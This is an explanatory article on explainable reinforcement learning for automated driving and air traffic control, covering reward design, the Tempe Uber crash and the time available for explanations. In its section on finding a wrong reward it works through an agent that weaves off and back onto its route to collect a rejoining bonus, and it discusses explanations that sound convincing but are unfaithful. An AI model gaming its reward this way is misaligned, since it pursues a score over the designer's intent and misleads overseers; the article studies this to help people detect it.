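# Explainable reinforcement learning in driving and air traffic control: explanations and safety assurance for time-critical decisions

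## Learning agents in cars and air traffic control

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that score higher. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent chooses using a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that turns an observation into an action. Researchers have trained such agents to drive cars through traffic and to steer aircraft away from one another, mostly in simulation. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make the reasons for an agent's actions understandable to people. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023), a survey written with human operators in mind, identifies both air traffic management and co-driving as fields where these agents are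 involved in time-critical decisions. In co-driving, a person and an automated system share the driving, and either may have to take over.

### One aircraft and a closed zone

Suppose an airliner is cruising along its route toward a block of airspace that the military has closed. Unless it turns, it will enter that airspace in three to four minutes. An agent has to steer it around the block.

The state is the agent's description of the current situation, such as the aircraft's position, its heading, and its distances from the route and the zone. It should include enough information that knowing what happened earlier would not improve a prediction of what happens next. The state can be very simple. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) described one aircraft's progress along a route with four numbers: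 the turn needed to face the next waypoint, the turn to the waypoint after that, the distance from the centre of the route, and the time since the last instruction.

The actions here are to turn left, turn right or hold course, with one choice a minute. The designer also has to write a reward. Let it be −100 for entering the zone, −1 for each minute off the route, and +10 for rejoining the route on the far side. (The numbers are invented for the example.) The agent's goal is the largest discounted sum of rewards over the whole flight:

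G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first minute, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, an aircraft that never turns scores −100 × 0.9³, or −72.9.

A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. A Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The Q-value of holding course is not −72.9, because the agent can still turn a minute later. Suppose turning left at once means five minutes off the route, turning left a minute late means six, and going round to the right means seven.

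| Action now | What follows | Q-value, γ = 0.9 | Q-value, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Five minutes off route, then rejoins | 1.81 | −1.63 |
| Hold course | Turns left a minute later, six minutes off route | 0.57 | −0.91 |
| Turn right | Seven minutes off route, then rejoins | −0.43 | −1.91 |

The best action is to turn left now with γ = 0.9 but to hold course with γ = 0.5, because a short-sighted agent gains by postponing the penalty for the detour. A controller watching the γ = 0.5 aircraft fly on towards closed airspace could not tell from its track whether the agent had failed to register the zone or was waiting to turn. The Q-values would not show which either, because each is a single number with no separate term for the zone.

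In practice, the agent starts without these totals and has to estimate them from experience. Some methods learn to predict the value of states or actions, and others adjust the policy directly. Carvell and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimisation, a common method that combines the two. It trains a policy alongside a critic, which predicts the total reward to expect from a state, and the policy becomes more likely to choose actions that turn out better than predicted. Because the critic scores states, not actions, this training doesn't directly produce Q-values that could be shown to people.

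An engineer could write out the closed-zone problem as a table and check every line, but realistic problems quickly become too large for this. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that observes its own aircraft and the three nearest others, then picks one of 27 combinations of heading, speed and level. A neural network replaces the table, and no single weight in it means "closed zone" or "turn early". What the agent has learned is in the hidden layers, where, as Vouros points out, neither the engineers who built the system nor its users can read it. Programs that label photographs are also hard to interpret, but agents are harder because the reason for an action lies partly in events that have not happened yet, and because several networks (policy, critic, sometimes a model of the reward) may have shaped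 the action together.

### Sharing the driving

In a car, the state holds the road layout and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. The actions are steering, braking and accelerating, and the agent chooses an action several times a second. How much of the driving a person still has to do depends on the level of automation. The engineering standards body SAE International defines the usual scale in its standard J3016.

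| Level | The system's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects errors unprompted |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions and requests a takeover when it must | May look away, but has to take over on request |
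| 4 | Drives in set conditions and brings the car to safety by itself | Need not take over within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Is a passenger |

Co-driving, in the sense used here, occurs mostly at Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver has to notice without prompting that the system is about to do something wrong. At Level 3, the system asks the driver to take over, but the driver may have been reading. Robotaxis operate at Level 4, where nobody in the car has a decision to make, so explanations mainly help engineers, investigators and remote staff.

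Published research uses reinforcement learning to train driving systems, both alone and combined with other methods. Lu and colleagues (2023), mostly at the robotaxi company Waymo, reported in *Imitation Is Not Enough* that a policy which first copied human drivers became safer in difficult scenes when a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road was added to its training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), at Apple, used no human examples in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their agents learned by driving among copies of themselves in a simulator for 1.6 billion kilometres. Later in 2025, Nvidia published Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, which was trained first on examples and then, in a last stage, with reinforcement learning. These papers do not show what runs in cars on sale today, and manufacturers publish little about how they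 train their products. That gap matters because a policy that mostly copied people, with some reward at the end, poses a different explanation problem from one trained only with a reward.

### Three layers of air traffic control

Air traffic control spreads its decisions over a much longer stretch of time, and different people hold them.

Flow management comes first. Hours or a day ahead, traffic managers delay or reroute flights so that no sector, the block of airspace that one controller position handles, receives too many aircraft. In the United States this work centres on a national command centre, where managers adjust schedules and trajectories to manage congestion, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control. An error at this stage usually causes delay or overloads a controller, and there is time to correct it.

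Li and colleagues list three duties for a controller of cruising traffic: accepting flights from the neighbouring sector and handing them on, watching for conflicts, and resolving them. En route, aircraft usually have to stay either 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a conflict is a predicted breach of both limits at once. The controller resolves it minutes ahead by assigning a new heading, level or speed. Two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each close 15 nautical miles a minute, so they are still 75 nautical miles apart five minutes before they would meet.

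If that fails, equipment on board the aircraft gives the warning instead. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which follows fixed rules and uses no reinforcement learning, commands a climb or descent when a collision may be about half a minute away or less. Pilots follow the command even if it contradicts the controller. They are not expected to weigh the reasons for it, because there is no time.

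So the driver of a partly automated car has roughly as long to act as the last layer does, and can see the whole task through the windscreen. The controller has minutes, but must divide them among many aircraft and is not aboard any of them. This difference determines the time budget, which is the time left before the last safe moment to act. Any explanation has to fit within that budget.

### What counts as an explanation

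Vouros distinguishes between "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent", which writers on this subject often use interchangeably. An *interpretation* is the content, drawn from a model that people can read, and *interpretability* is a system's ability to supply it. An *explanation* is the form in which that content reaches the user, as text, a picture or a sound, and *explainability* is the ability to produce it. *Transparency* also requires that the explanations be understandable where people actually use the system, under the constraints of that work.

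In the closed-zone example, the interpretation might be that avoiding the zone carried more weight in the decision than avoiding a detour. The explanation would be a highlighted zone on the radar display with four words beside it. The system is transparent only if a controller handling a dozen other aircraft can take that in and still act. Vouros lists time as one of the constraints and notes that a lengthy explanation in an emergency can make a system unacceptable to use. By this standard, a correct explanation that arrives too late fails, so test-bench results alone cannot show that a method is transparent.

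He also distinguishes between explaining a single decision and explaining the whole policy. The outcome explanation problem concerns one response in one state, such as why the agent is turning left now. The model explanation problem concerns the agent's general behaviour, such as which side of a closed zone it favours, how late it will leave a turn, and what it gives up for a shorter route. Model inspection, a further task, displays a network's internal numbers, which may not make the agent's behaviour any clearer. A driver who learns that the car braked for a cyclist still does not know whether it brakes for cyclists in the dark. People can build up knowledge of the whole policy in training, before a shift or a journey, but they have to take in the reason for a single decision in the time available when it is made.

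What counts as one decision depends on the agent's design. Agents for air traffic control often learn to act in small steps, so a turn that a controller would give as one instruction, "turn left 30 degrees", comes out as three turns of 10 degrees. Carvell and colleagues added a procedure that combines a series of such actions from their trained agent into a single instruction. With this procedure, an agent with five basic actions performed about as well on lateral routes as one trained with 37. They did this to reduce the load on pilots and radio frequencies, but it also gives a controller one instruction to question instead of three that make little sense on their own.

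### What is in use in late 2026

Controllers still decide on separation themselves. According to Carvell and colleagues, the most advanced tools in UK control rooms predict where aircraft will go, help identify conflicts and let the controller try out an instruction before giving it, but do not suggest instructions. Reinforcement learning agents for separation remain in simulators. Carvell and colleagues' own agent, built in the British research programme Project Bluebird, handled one or two aircraft at a time in an invented sector. Li and colleagues reached a success rate of 94.1% in their densest simulated traffic, with about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best method. This improves on other agents but is nowhere near what a control room would need, and Li and colleagues say such systems require extensive validation before use. Much of the earlier work also simplified the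 task. Carvell and colleagues point to agents that could change only speed or never used the vertical dimension, and to rewards that penalised a loss of separation but gave no credit for leaving a margin in case something went wrong.

The AI system that has drawn the most attention, the FAA's SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), works in flow management. The FAA began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it on 10 November to all 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic. Specialists at the centres study about 200 streams of data on weather, schedules, traffic and staffing. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that they forward scheduling recommendations to the national command centre, which sends them to local facilities, where managers accept or reject them. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management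 of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that the system is used for planning before departure and that controllers remain responsible for separation. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported at the September launch that the purpose was to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

No public information indicates that SMART is a reinforcement learning agent. The fact sheet specifies only "AI", and *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* by Davis describes predictive AI and machine learning, as opposed to generative AI. Aerospace America described an older airline product from the same maker, Air Space Intelligence, as finding patterns that link weather and congestion to previous decisions. That is closer to learning from examples than from reward, but it is only weak evidence about SMART. SMART is relevant here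 because its software makes recommendations that several people in turn may reject.

There is little evidence of how well SMART works. The FAA credits it with rerouting 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the count does not show how often the advice was bad or how often managers rejected it. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats questioned the expansion, calling SMART a "largely untested system" and asking for the data behind its validation, CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reported. Their letter also cited the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, three days after the expansion. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reported that technicians traced that failure to a newly installed network router, and that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because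 it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

Germany's aerospace centre, DLR, has tried a closer partnership, though only in simulation. Its four-year LOKI project was scheduled to end in March 2026, according to its scientific lead, Bruder (2024). Its partners included the German and Austrian air traffic services and the European regulator. The project built a digital controller, DIRC (Digital Interactive Reliable Controller), that can take over some tasks completely and agree with the human controller on how to divide the work. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that the two together handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. This is the developer's own figure, and an upper bound. DLR also found that good performance was not enough to win people's trust. They also wanted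 clear information about what the system could and could not do, suitable training, and new functions introduced gradually. DLR's project description says only that DIRC uses "artificial intelligence and machine learning techniques", so these results can't yet be treated as evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

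## Why people need to understand the agent

The reasons for explaining an agent to its developers may not apply to the people who work with it. Vouros writes that engineers need to know how the agent works internally, while operators need to know how it reached a particular decision, especially when that decision is not the obvious one. Assessors and accident investigators have different needs from both groups.

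### Accepting an action or taking over

A driver or controller who watches an agent can mistakenly let a bad action go ahead or override a good one. In the closed-zone example, a controller who takes over from the γ = 0.5 aircraft wastes effort if the agent is waiting to turn, while one who does nothing risks an incursion if the agent never registered the zone. A good explanation helps the controller tell which is happening. It must lead people to accept more good actions and fewer bad ones, and they would be better off without an explanation that simply makes them accept more of both.

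Vouros argues that operators also need to understand the whole policy well enough to judge beforehand when to trust the agent and when to take control. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for air traffic, railways and power grids. They want agents that help people understand their outputs, learn from them and assess their limits, partly because operators must keep their own skills as automation takes over more of the thinking. Their article is a perspective by researchers and network operators and does not measure this benefit.

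### Finding a wrong reward

An agent pursues the reward its designer wrote, which may differ from what the designer wanted. The closed-zone reward has a fault of this kind. It pays +10 for rejoining the route on the far side of the zone, and nothing limits the agent to collecting that once. The Q-values in the earlier table stop at the first bonus, but the flight goes on. Past the zone, an aircraft that holds course earns 0. One that leaves the route for a minute and comes back earns

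−1 + 0.9 × 10 = +8,

and can then do it again. With γ = 0.5 the gain is still +4. Either way, the best policy is to weave along the route until the flight ends. The designer wanted the aircraft to be on its route and wrote a reward for returning to it.

A developer who sees the weaving knows that something is wrong, but a faulty position reading or too little training could produce a similar track. An explanation that broke down the expected reward by source would show that the agent makes each turn for the rejoining bonus.

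Mistakes like this also get into published work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and found several common design flaws. The checks apply to the reward itself, so a developer can run them before training an agent, but they can't show what an agent has learned from a reward that passes.

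There is some evidence that explanations help people find faults in trained agents. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared two tools in a debugging task. HIGHLIGHTS showed participants summary videos of the agent's behaviour, while ASQ-IT let them describe a kind of situation and watch clips of the agent in it. The ASQ-IT group scored better, explored more rigorously and was more open to new hypotheses, while the HIGHLIGHTS group was more frustrated and less confident. The study was small enough to report participant by participant, and because both groups had an explanation tool, it cannot show how either tool compares with ordinary debugging.

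### Approving what no test has covered

An assessor has to judge from a limited set of tests how the agent will act in untested situations, so it helps to know whether the agent passed for the right reason. In one example from medical imaging, the system was an image classification network, not a reinforcement learning agent. Its developers noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's body. A network like that can score well in one hospital and fail when the equipment changes.

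Even when the law doesn't require explanations, assessors have a reason to ask for them. Valle, Lema and colleagues write in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that the lack of explanations limits how far air traffic services accept higher automation, especially in certification and training.

Reinforcement learning makes the assessor's job even harder because the agent's actions have delayed consequences. Turning an aircraft to resolve one conflict may create another eight minutes later.

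Often the outcome also depends on several agents. Valle and colleagues describe a flow management prototype in which every flight is an agent. At each ten-minute step of a simulated day, each agent observes the demand in the sectors its flight will cross and adds between 0 and 10 minutes to that flight's ground delay. If a flight ends up 30 minutes late, the other agents' decisions are part of the reason, so an explanation of that flight's decisions alone would be incomplete.

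The same prototype dealt with every overload in the airspace together. Today's managers work on one sector at a time and would never have made such a plan, so they could not check it against one of their own. Human skill is also not always a useful guide to what an explanation should contain. Vouros gives the example of tying shoelaces, which people can demonstrate far more easily than describe.

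### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes separate stages for detecting objects, classifying them, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion. The case concerns automated driving in general, because the report does not describe an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

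| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and next lane |
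| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

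The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the car hit her. The system failed because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. By then, the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the collision, and the design did not permit hard braking just to make a collision less severe.

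From about six seconds to about one second before impact, the operator was looking down towards the phone on which she was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

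An explanation on a screen would not have helped the safety driver, because she was not looking and the system itself did not correctly assess the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. Automatic braking might have helped, but Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

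For the investigators, however, the reasons were essential. The speed and track alone would have shown them only that the car did not brake. The logged classifications and predictions pointed to specific faults, and Uber changed the software to address each one. It now keeps an object's history when its classification changes, allows for people crossing mid-block, and no longer delays emergency braking. When Uber simulated the scene with software from September 2018, the system identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, but it did test whether the explanation of the crash was right.

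A reinforcement learning agent might leave a much less informative record. The Tempe logs were readable because engineers had built the system in stages with named outputs. If a single network turned sensor readings directly into steering and braking, its log would hold the readings, the actions and perhaps the predicted rewards, but no entry such as "bicycle, next lane". Investigators could still replay the scene with one change, such as removing the bicycle, and see whether the agent braked. They would need the stored sensor data and the exact version of the network, so someone has to arrange to keep both before an accident happens.

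### Building a readable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build models people can understand rather than try to explain opaque ones. Her examples are prediction models, not reinforcement learning agents. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, yet three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences are about as accurate. In her work on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

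She also objects to the explanations themselves. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace the model. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Developers then have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

Rudin's argument for interpretable models applies better to air traffic control than to driving. She finds little difference in performance between simple and complex models when the data consist of meaningful features. Carvell and colleagues' agent worked from four such features, so a small set of rules could plausibly match it. A car has to interpret camera images and laser scans. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with this kind of data, and claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her evidence also comes from single predictions,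 not from chains of decisions in which each action changes the next situation.

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 54 works on policies whose form people can understand, such as rules, decision trees and equations, and 34 that train a readable model to imitate an opaque agent. The first figure slightly overstates the work on interpretability, since 20 of the 54 split a task into subtasks and only 12 of those focus on interpretability. Neither figure shows whether the agents can handle busy traffic. Vouros agrees with Rudin that nobody should assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but he points out that a deep reinforcement learning method may need several readable models whose workings affect one another.

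A readable policy can also leave the reason for an agent's behaviour unexplained. The weaving aircraft follows a simple rule. Once past the zone, it leaves the route and rejoins it a minute later. This rule predicts every turn but does not reveal the bonus that caused the turns. Rudin's objection is therefore a good reason to try a simple policy first, but the purpose of that policy still needs explaining. She also suggests requiring organisations that offer an opaque model to report how well readable models perform on the same task. Developers of conflict resolution agents could do this now.

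### When a good record is enough

When too many flights are due in a sector, air traffic managers limit the number that may enter, and an algorithm called CASA (Computer Assisted Slot Allocation), run by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, calculates each flight's delay. Valle and colleagues report that operators regard CASA as a black box but trust it because it solves the imbalances between demand and capacity. If good results are enough for operators to trust CASA, a learning agent with a good record might not need explaining either.

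The comparison with CASA holds for some learning agents. Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, CASA follows a procedure that engineers wrote, so the people responsible for it understand how it works, although its users don't. Its results are also easy to judge, because each time managers see within hours whether the overload has gone. A poor allocation usually just wastes time. A learning agent that only assigned ground delays could earn trust in much the same way, although an airline that kept receiving the longest delays would still want to know why.

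A record of past runs is much weaker evidence in conflict resolution and driving, because the failures that matter are rare and severe. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the collision. Even if all those runs had ended safely, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one run in 17,000 ends in a collision. That calculation also assumes that the software and the conditions stayed the same, and retraining an agent changes its policy. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing mid-block, so the hazard that the design failed to account for was a familiar one.

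Operators are also less likely to notice a failure when automation rarely fails, according to research cited by the NTSB. As an agent improves, its developers can therefore rely less on a human supervisor to catch its remaining failures.

### Explanations that persuade without being true

An explanation can also do harm by being convincing when it explains little. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected a network's answer. For one photograph of a dog, the map offered as evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A viewer who saw only the first map would probably find it convincing, although it shows only which parts of the image the network used, not how it used them. Her example concerns image classification, but a highlighted aircraft on a radar display could mislead a controller in the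 same way.

Even a high-fidelity stand-in model can choose the same actions as the agent for different reasons, in which case its explanations are not faithful. Suppose a display wrongly showed "avoiding closed zone" beside the weaving aircraft each time it left its route. Because the zone is nearby and the turn leads away from it, a busy controller might well accept the message and miss the fault.

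Developers can test an explanation in the simulator before anyone relies on the display, by repeating the situation with the zone open. If the aircraft still weaves, the zone was not the reason and the explanation is false. Such tests can rule out bad explanations, but a driver or controller has no time to run one in the middle of a decision and has to trust that somebody else has checked.

### Which tasks need an explanation

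An explanation is necessary only if nothing else can serve the same purpose. The case for explanations is therefore weakest for a driver with seconds to act and strongest for developers and investigators, who must find the cause of a problem before they can correct it and usually have days or months to look.

| Person and task | Explanation is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driver deciding whether to take over | Replaceable in the moment, useful beforehand | An early warning or automatic braking works faster; knowing the system's limits helps before the journey |
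| Controller deciding whether to accept a conflict resolution | Useful | It can separate a missed hazard from a late plan, though a display of where the aircraft will go may do the same |
| Flow manager deciding whether to accept a delay plan | Mostly replaceable | Results are frequent and visible, and there is time to correct them; disputes over fairness still need reasons |
| Developer looking for a wrong reward | Necessary | Behaviour can reveal a fault without identifying its cause |
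| Assessor approving the agent | Useful, sometimes replaceable | It shows where tests may mislead; a separate safeguard that limits the agent's actions can carry part of the safety claim |
| Investigator after an accident | Necessary | Without the cause, nobody knows what to change |

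## How much time there is for an explanation

A driver or controller can use an explanation to accept or reject an action only while there is still time to change the outcome. Six steps use up that time. The system detects the problem, computes an explanation and displays it. The person reads the explanation and decides what to do. Then the vehicle responds. For a person who waits for the explanation before acting, these steps add up:

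t_detect + t_compute + t_display + t_read + t_decide + t_respond < T

T is the time until the car would hit the obstacle, or the two aircraft would meet, if nobody acted. The last term, t_respond, is how long before that point the vehicle must begin its manoeuvre. The other five steps must therefore fit within a time budget of T − t_respond.

Some of the steps can overlap. A car can sound an alarm while it is still computing the reason, and a driver can start braking before reading the explanation. That saves time, but the explanation then does not affect the driver's first response.

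### Ninety metres on a motorway

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a stationary obstacle comes into view 90 m ahead. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the distance it needs to stop is

v² / 2a = 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 m.

The car covers the remaining 33.75 m in 1.1 seconds. If we assume, for illustration, that detection takes 0.2 seconds and that computing and displaying the explanation take 0.1 seconds each, about 0.7 seconds remain. Someone reading four words a second, also an assumed figure, would get through fewer than three words and have no time left to make a decision.

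Drivers usually need longer than 1.1 seconds even without an explanation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control from an automated car. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. In one analysis it cites, of 520 cases, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In another, of 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the average was 1.14 seconds.

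In the example, a driver who brakes fully after the shorter average of 1.14 seconds brakes slightly too late and hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h. A driver who takes the longer average of 2.72 seconds has 8.4 m left and hits it at about 100 km/h. The comparison is rough, because drivers tend to react faster when the situation is urgent, and takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues found that takeover times are typically right-skewed, which means that some drivers need far longer than the mean.

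A machine can work within such a budget. UN Regulation No. 157, from the United Nations body UNECE, covers automated lane keeping, whether or not reinforcement learning is involved. Provided that the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a slower vehicle cutting in whenever the time to collision is longer than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference between the two speeds. The first term is t_respond for braking at 6 m/s², so 0.35 seconds remain for everything else. At a closing speed of 30 m/s the formula gives 2.85 seconds, slightly less than the 3 seconds in the example. None of the average takeover times above would fit into 0.35 seconds.

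### Warning the driver earlier

Warning the driver sooner would allow more time for an explanation. Researchers on takeovers measure the warning time up to the obstacle itself, so the time needed for braking, 1.9 seconds at 30 m/s, must be subtracted. A seven-second warning, which is common in experiments, leaves 5.1 seconds before the driver must brake. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds then has 2.4 seconds left to read an explanation, enough for about nine words. With a four-second warning, the same driver would be 0.6 seconds late even without an explanation. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites an experiment by Huang and Pitts in which drivers reacted faster with a four-second warning than with a seven-second one, but took over less well.

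Most of those 2.4 seconds are a safety margin rather than spare time for an explanation. Liang and colleagues propose setting the warning time to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer, which allows for errors in the prediction and eases the pressure on the driver. Earlier studies recommended warning times that imply a mean buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One study tried buffers of three to six seconds and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions within its preset limit. Four seconds plus 2.72 leaves less than 0.3 seconds of a seven-second warning, and a driver who spends longer than that on an explanation cuts into the buffer.

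Much longer warnings also have drawbacks. Earlier experiments summarised in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) found that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, that takeovers were safest and least demanding with seven, and that drivers were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30. At 30 m/s, a car travels 480 m in 16 seconds. It can give that much notice of its motorway exit or of roadworks on its map, but rarely of a pedestrian or a fallen load. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the warning gets longer but get worse once it is longer than necessary. In one study they cite, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

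*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested real vehicles and found that one car requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on those requests would react too late, whatever the display showed. The results do not indicate that either car used reinforcement learning.

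The form of the message also affects how long it takes to understand. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, note that spoken words explain more than other signals but take longer to understand. Drivers understand simple sounds faster and feel a vibrating seat at once, although they may confuse the signals if there are too many. Pictures and text on a screen carry a lot of information but are less useful to a driver watching a video. In the seconds before a takeover, a tone or vibration is therefore the best way to make the request, with at most a symbol or a few words to give the reason.

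### Two aircraft head-on

Air traffic controllers usually have more time. If two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same level, at 450 knots each, and the system flags the conflict ten minutes before they would meet, they are still 150 nautical miles apart. The reinforcement learning agent that Valle and colleagues tested for conflict resolution also projects each flight ten minutes ahead. It receives new radar tracks and flight plans every 30 seconds and can turn an aircraft by 10 or 20 degrees.

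If one aircraft turns by an angle θ and the other holds its course, the closest they come is

D × sin(θ/2),

where D is the distance between them when the turn is complete. To keep them 5 nautical miles apart with a 20-degree turn, D must be at least 28.8 nautical miles. They close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so the turn has to be complete 115 seconds before they would meet. A 10-degree turn needs 57.4 nautical miles, or 230 seconds.

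The table below shows how much time the controller has left to read and decide. It assumes that the data behind the warning are 30 seconds old, the maximum in Valle and colleagues' system. The other allowances are illustrative: 10 seconds for the radio call, 5 for the readback, in which the pilot repeats the instruction for the controller to check, and 20 for the pilot to act and the aircraft to respond. The last column replaces the turn with a descent of 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute. The descent takes 30 seconds and must be finished before the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other, which happens 20 seconds before they would meet.

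| Seconds | 10 minutes left, 10° turn | 10 minutes left, 20° turn | 2 minutes left, 20° turn | 2 minutes left, descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the aircraft would meet | 600 | 600 | 120 | 120 |
| Age of the data | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Radio call | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Readback | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Pilot acts, aircraft responds | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Manoeuvre creates the separation | −230 | −115 | −115 | −50 |
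| Left to compute, display, read and decide | 305 | 420 | −60 | 5 |

With ten minutes' warning and a 20-degree turn, the controller has seven minutes, about 370 times as long as the driver in the road example. Few controllers could spend all of that time on one conflict. A controller who divided it equally among 12 aircraft would have 35 seconds for each. Waiting also forces the aircraft to make a larger detour long before it becomes dangerous, because the gentler turn is no longer enough after 305 seconds.

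With two minutes left, a 20-degree turn is already a minute too late. A descent still works if the level below is free, but it leaves the controller only five seconds. In that time, the controller could perhaps read out an instruction already on the screen, but could not study the reasons for it. The same controller and agent can therefore have seven minutes for one conflict and five seconds for the next. A display designed only for the ten-minute case would fail in the two-minute case, so the length of an explanation should depend on the time left in each conflict.

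Flow managers are rarely short of time to read an explanation. Valle and colleagues' other prototype plans ground delays the day before the flights, so reading time hardly limits what it can show.

### Before, during and after the event

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort explanations for automated driving into four classes by how soon they have to arrive.

| Class | Time scale | Example |
|---|---|---|
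| Immediate feedback | Milliseconds | Why the car has just braked hard |
| Perceptual explanation | Seconds | The car has detected a pedestrian or a stop sign |
| Behavioural explanation | Seconds to minutes | Why the car is about to change its route |
| Post-trip explanation | Minutes to years | What led to a critical event on the journey |

These proposed classes are not based on measurements. Atakishiyev's doctoral thesis, *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), includes a consensus on when to give explanations in its list of future work.

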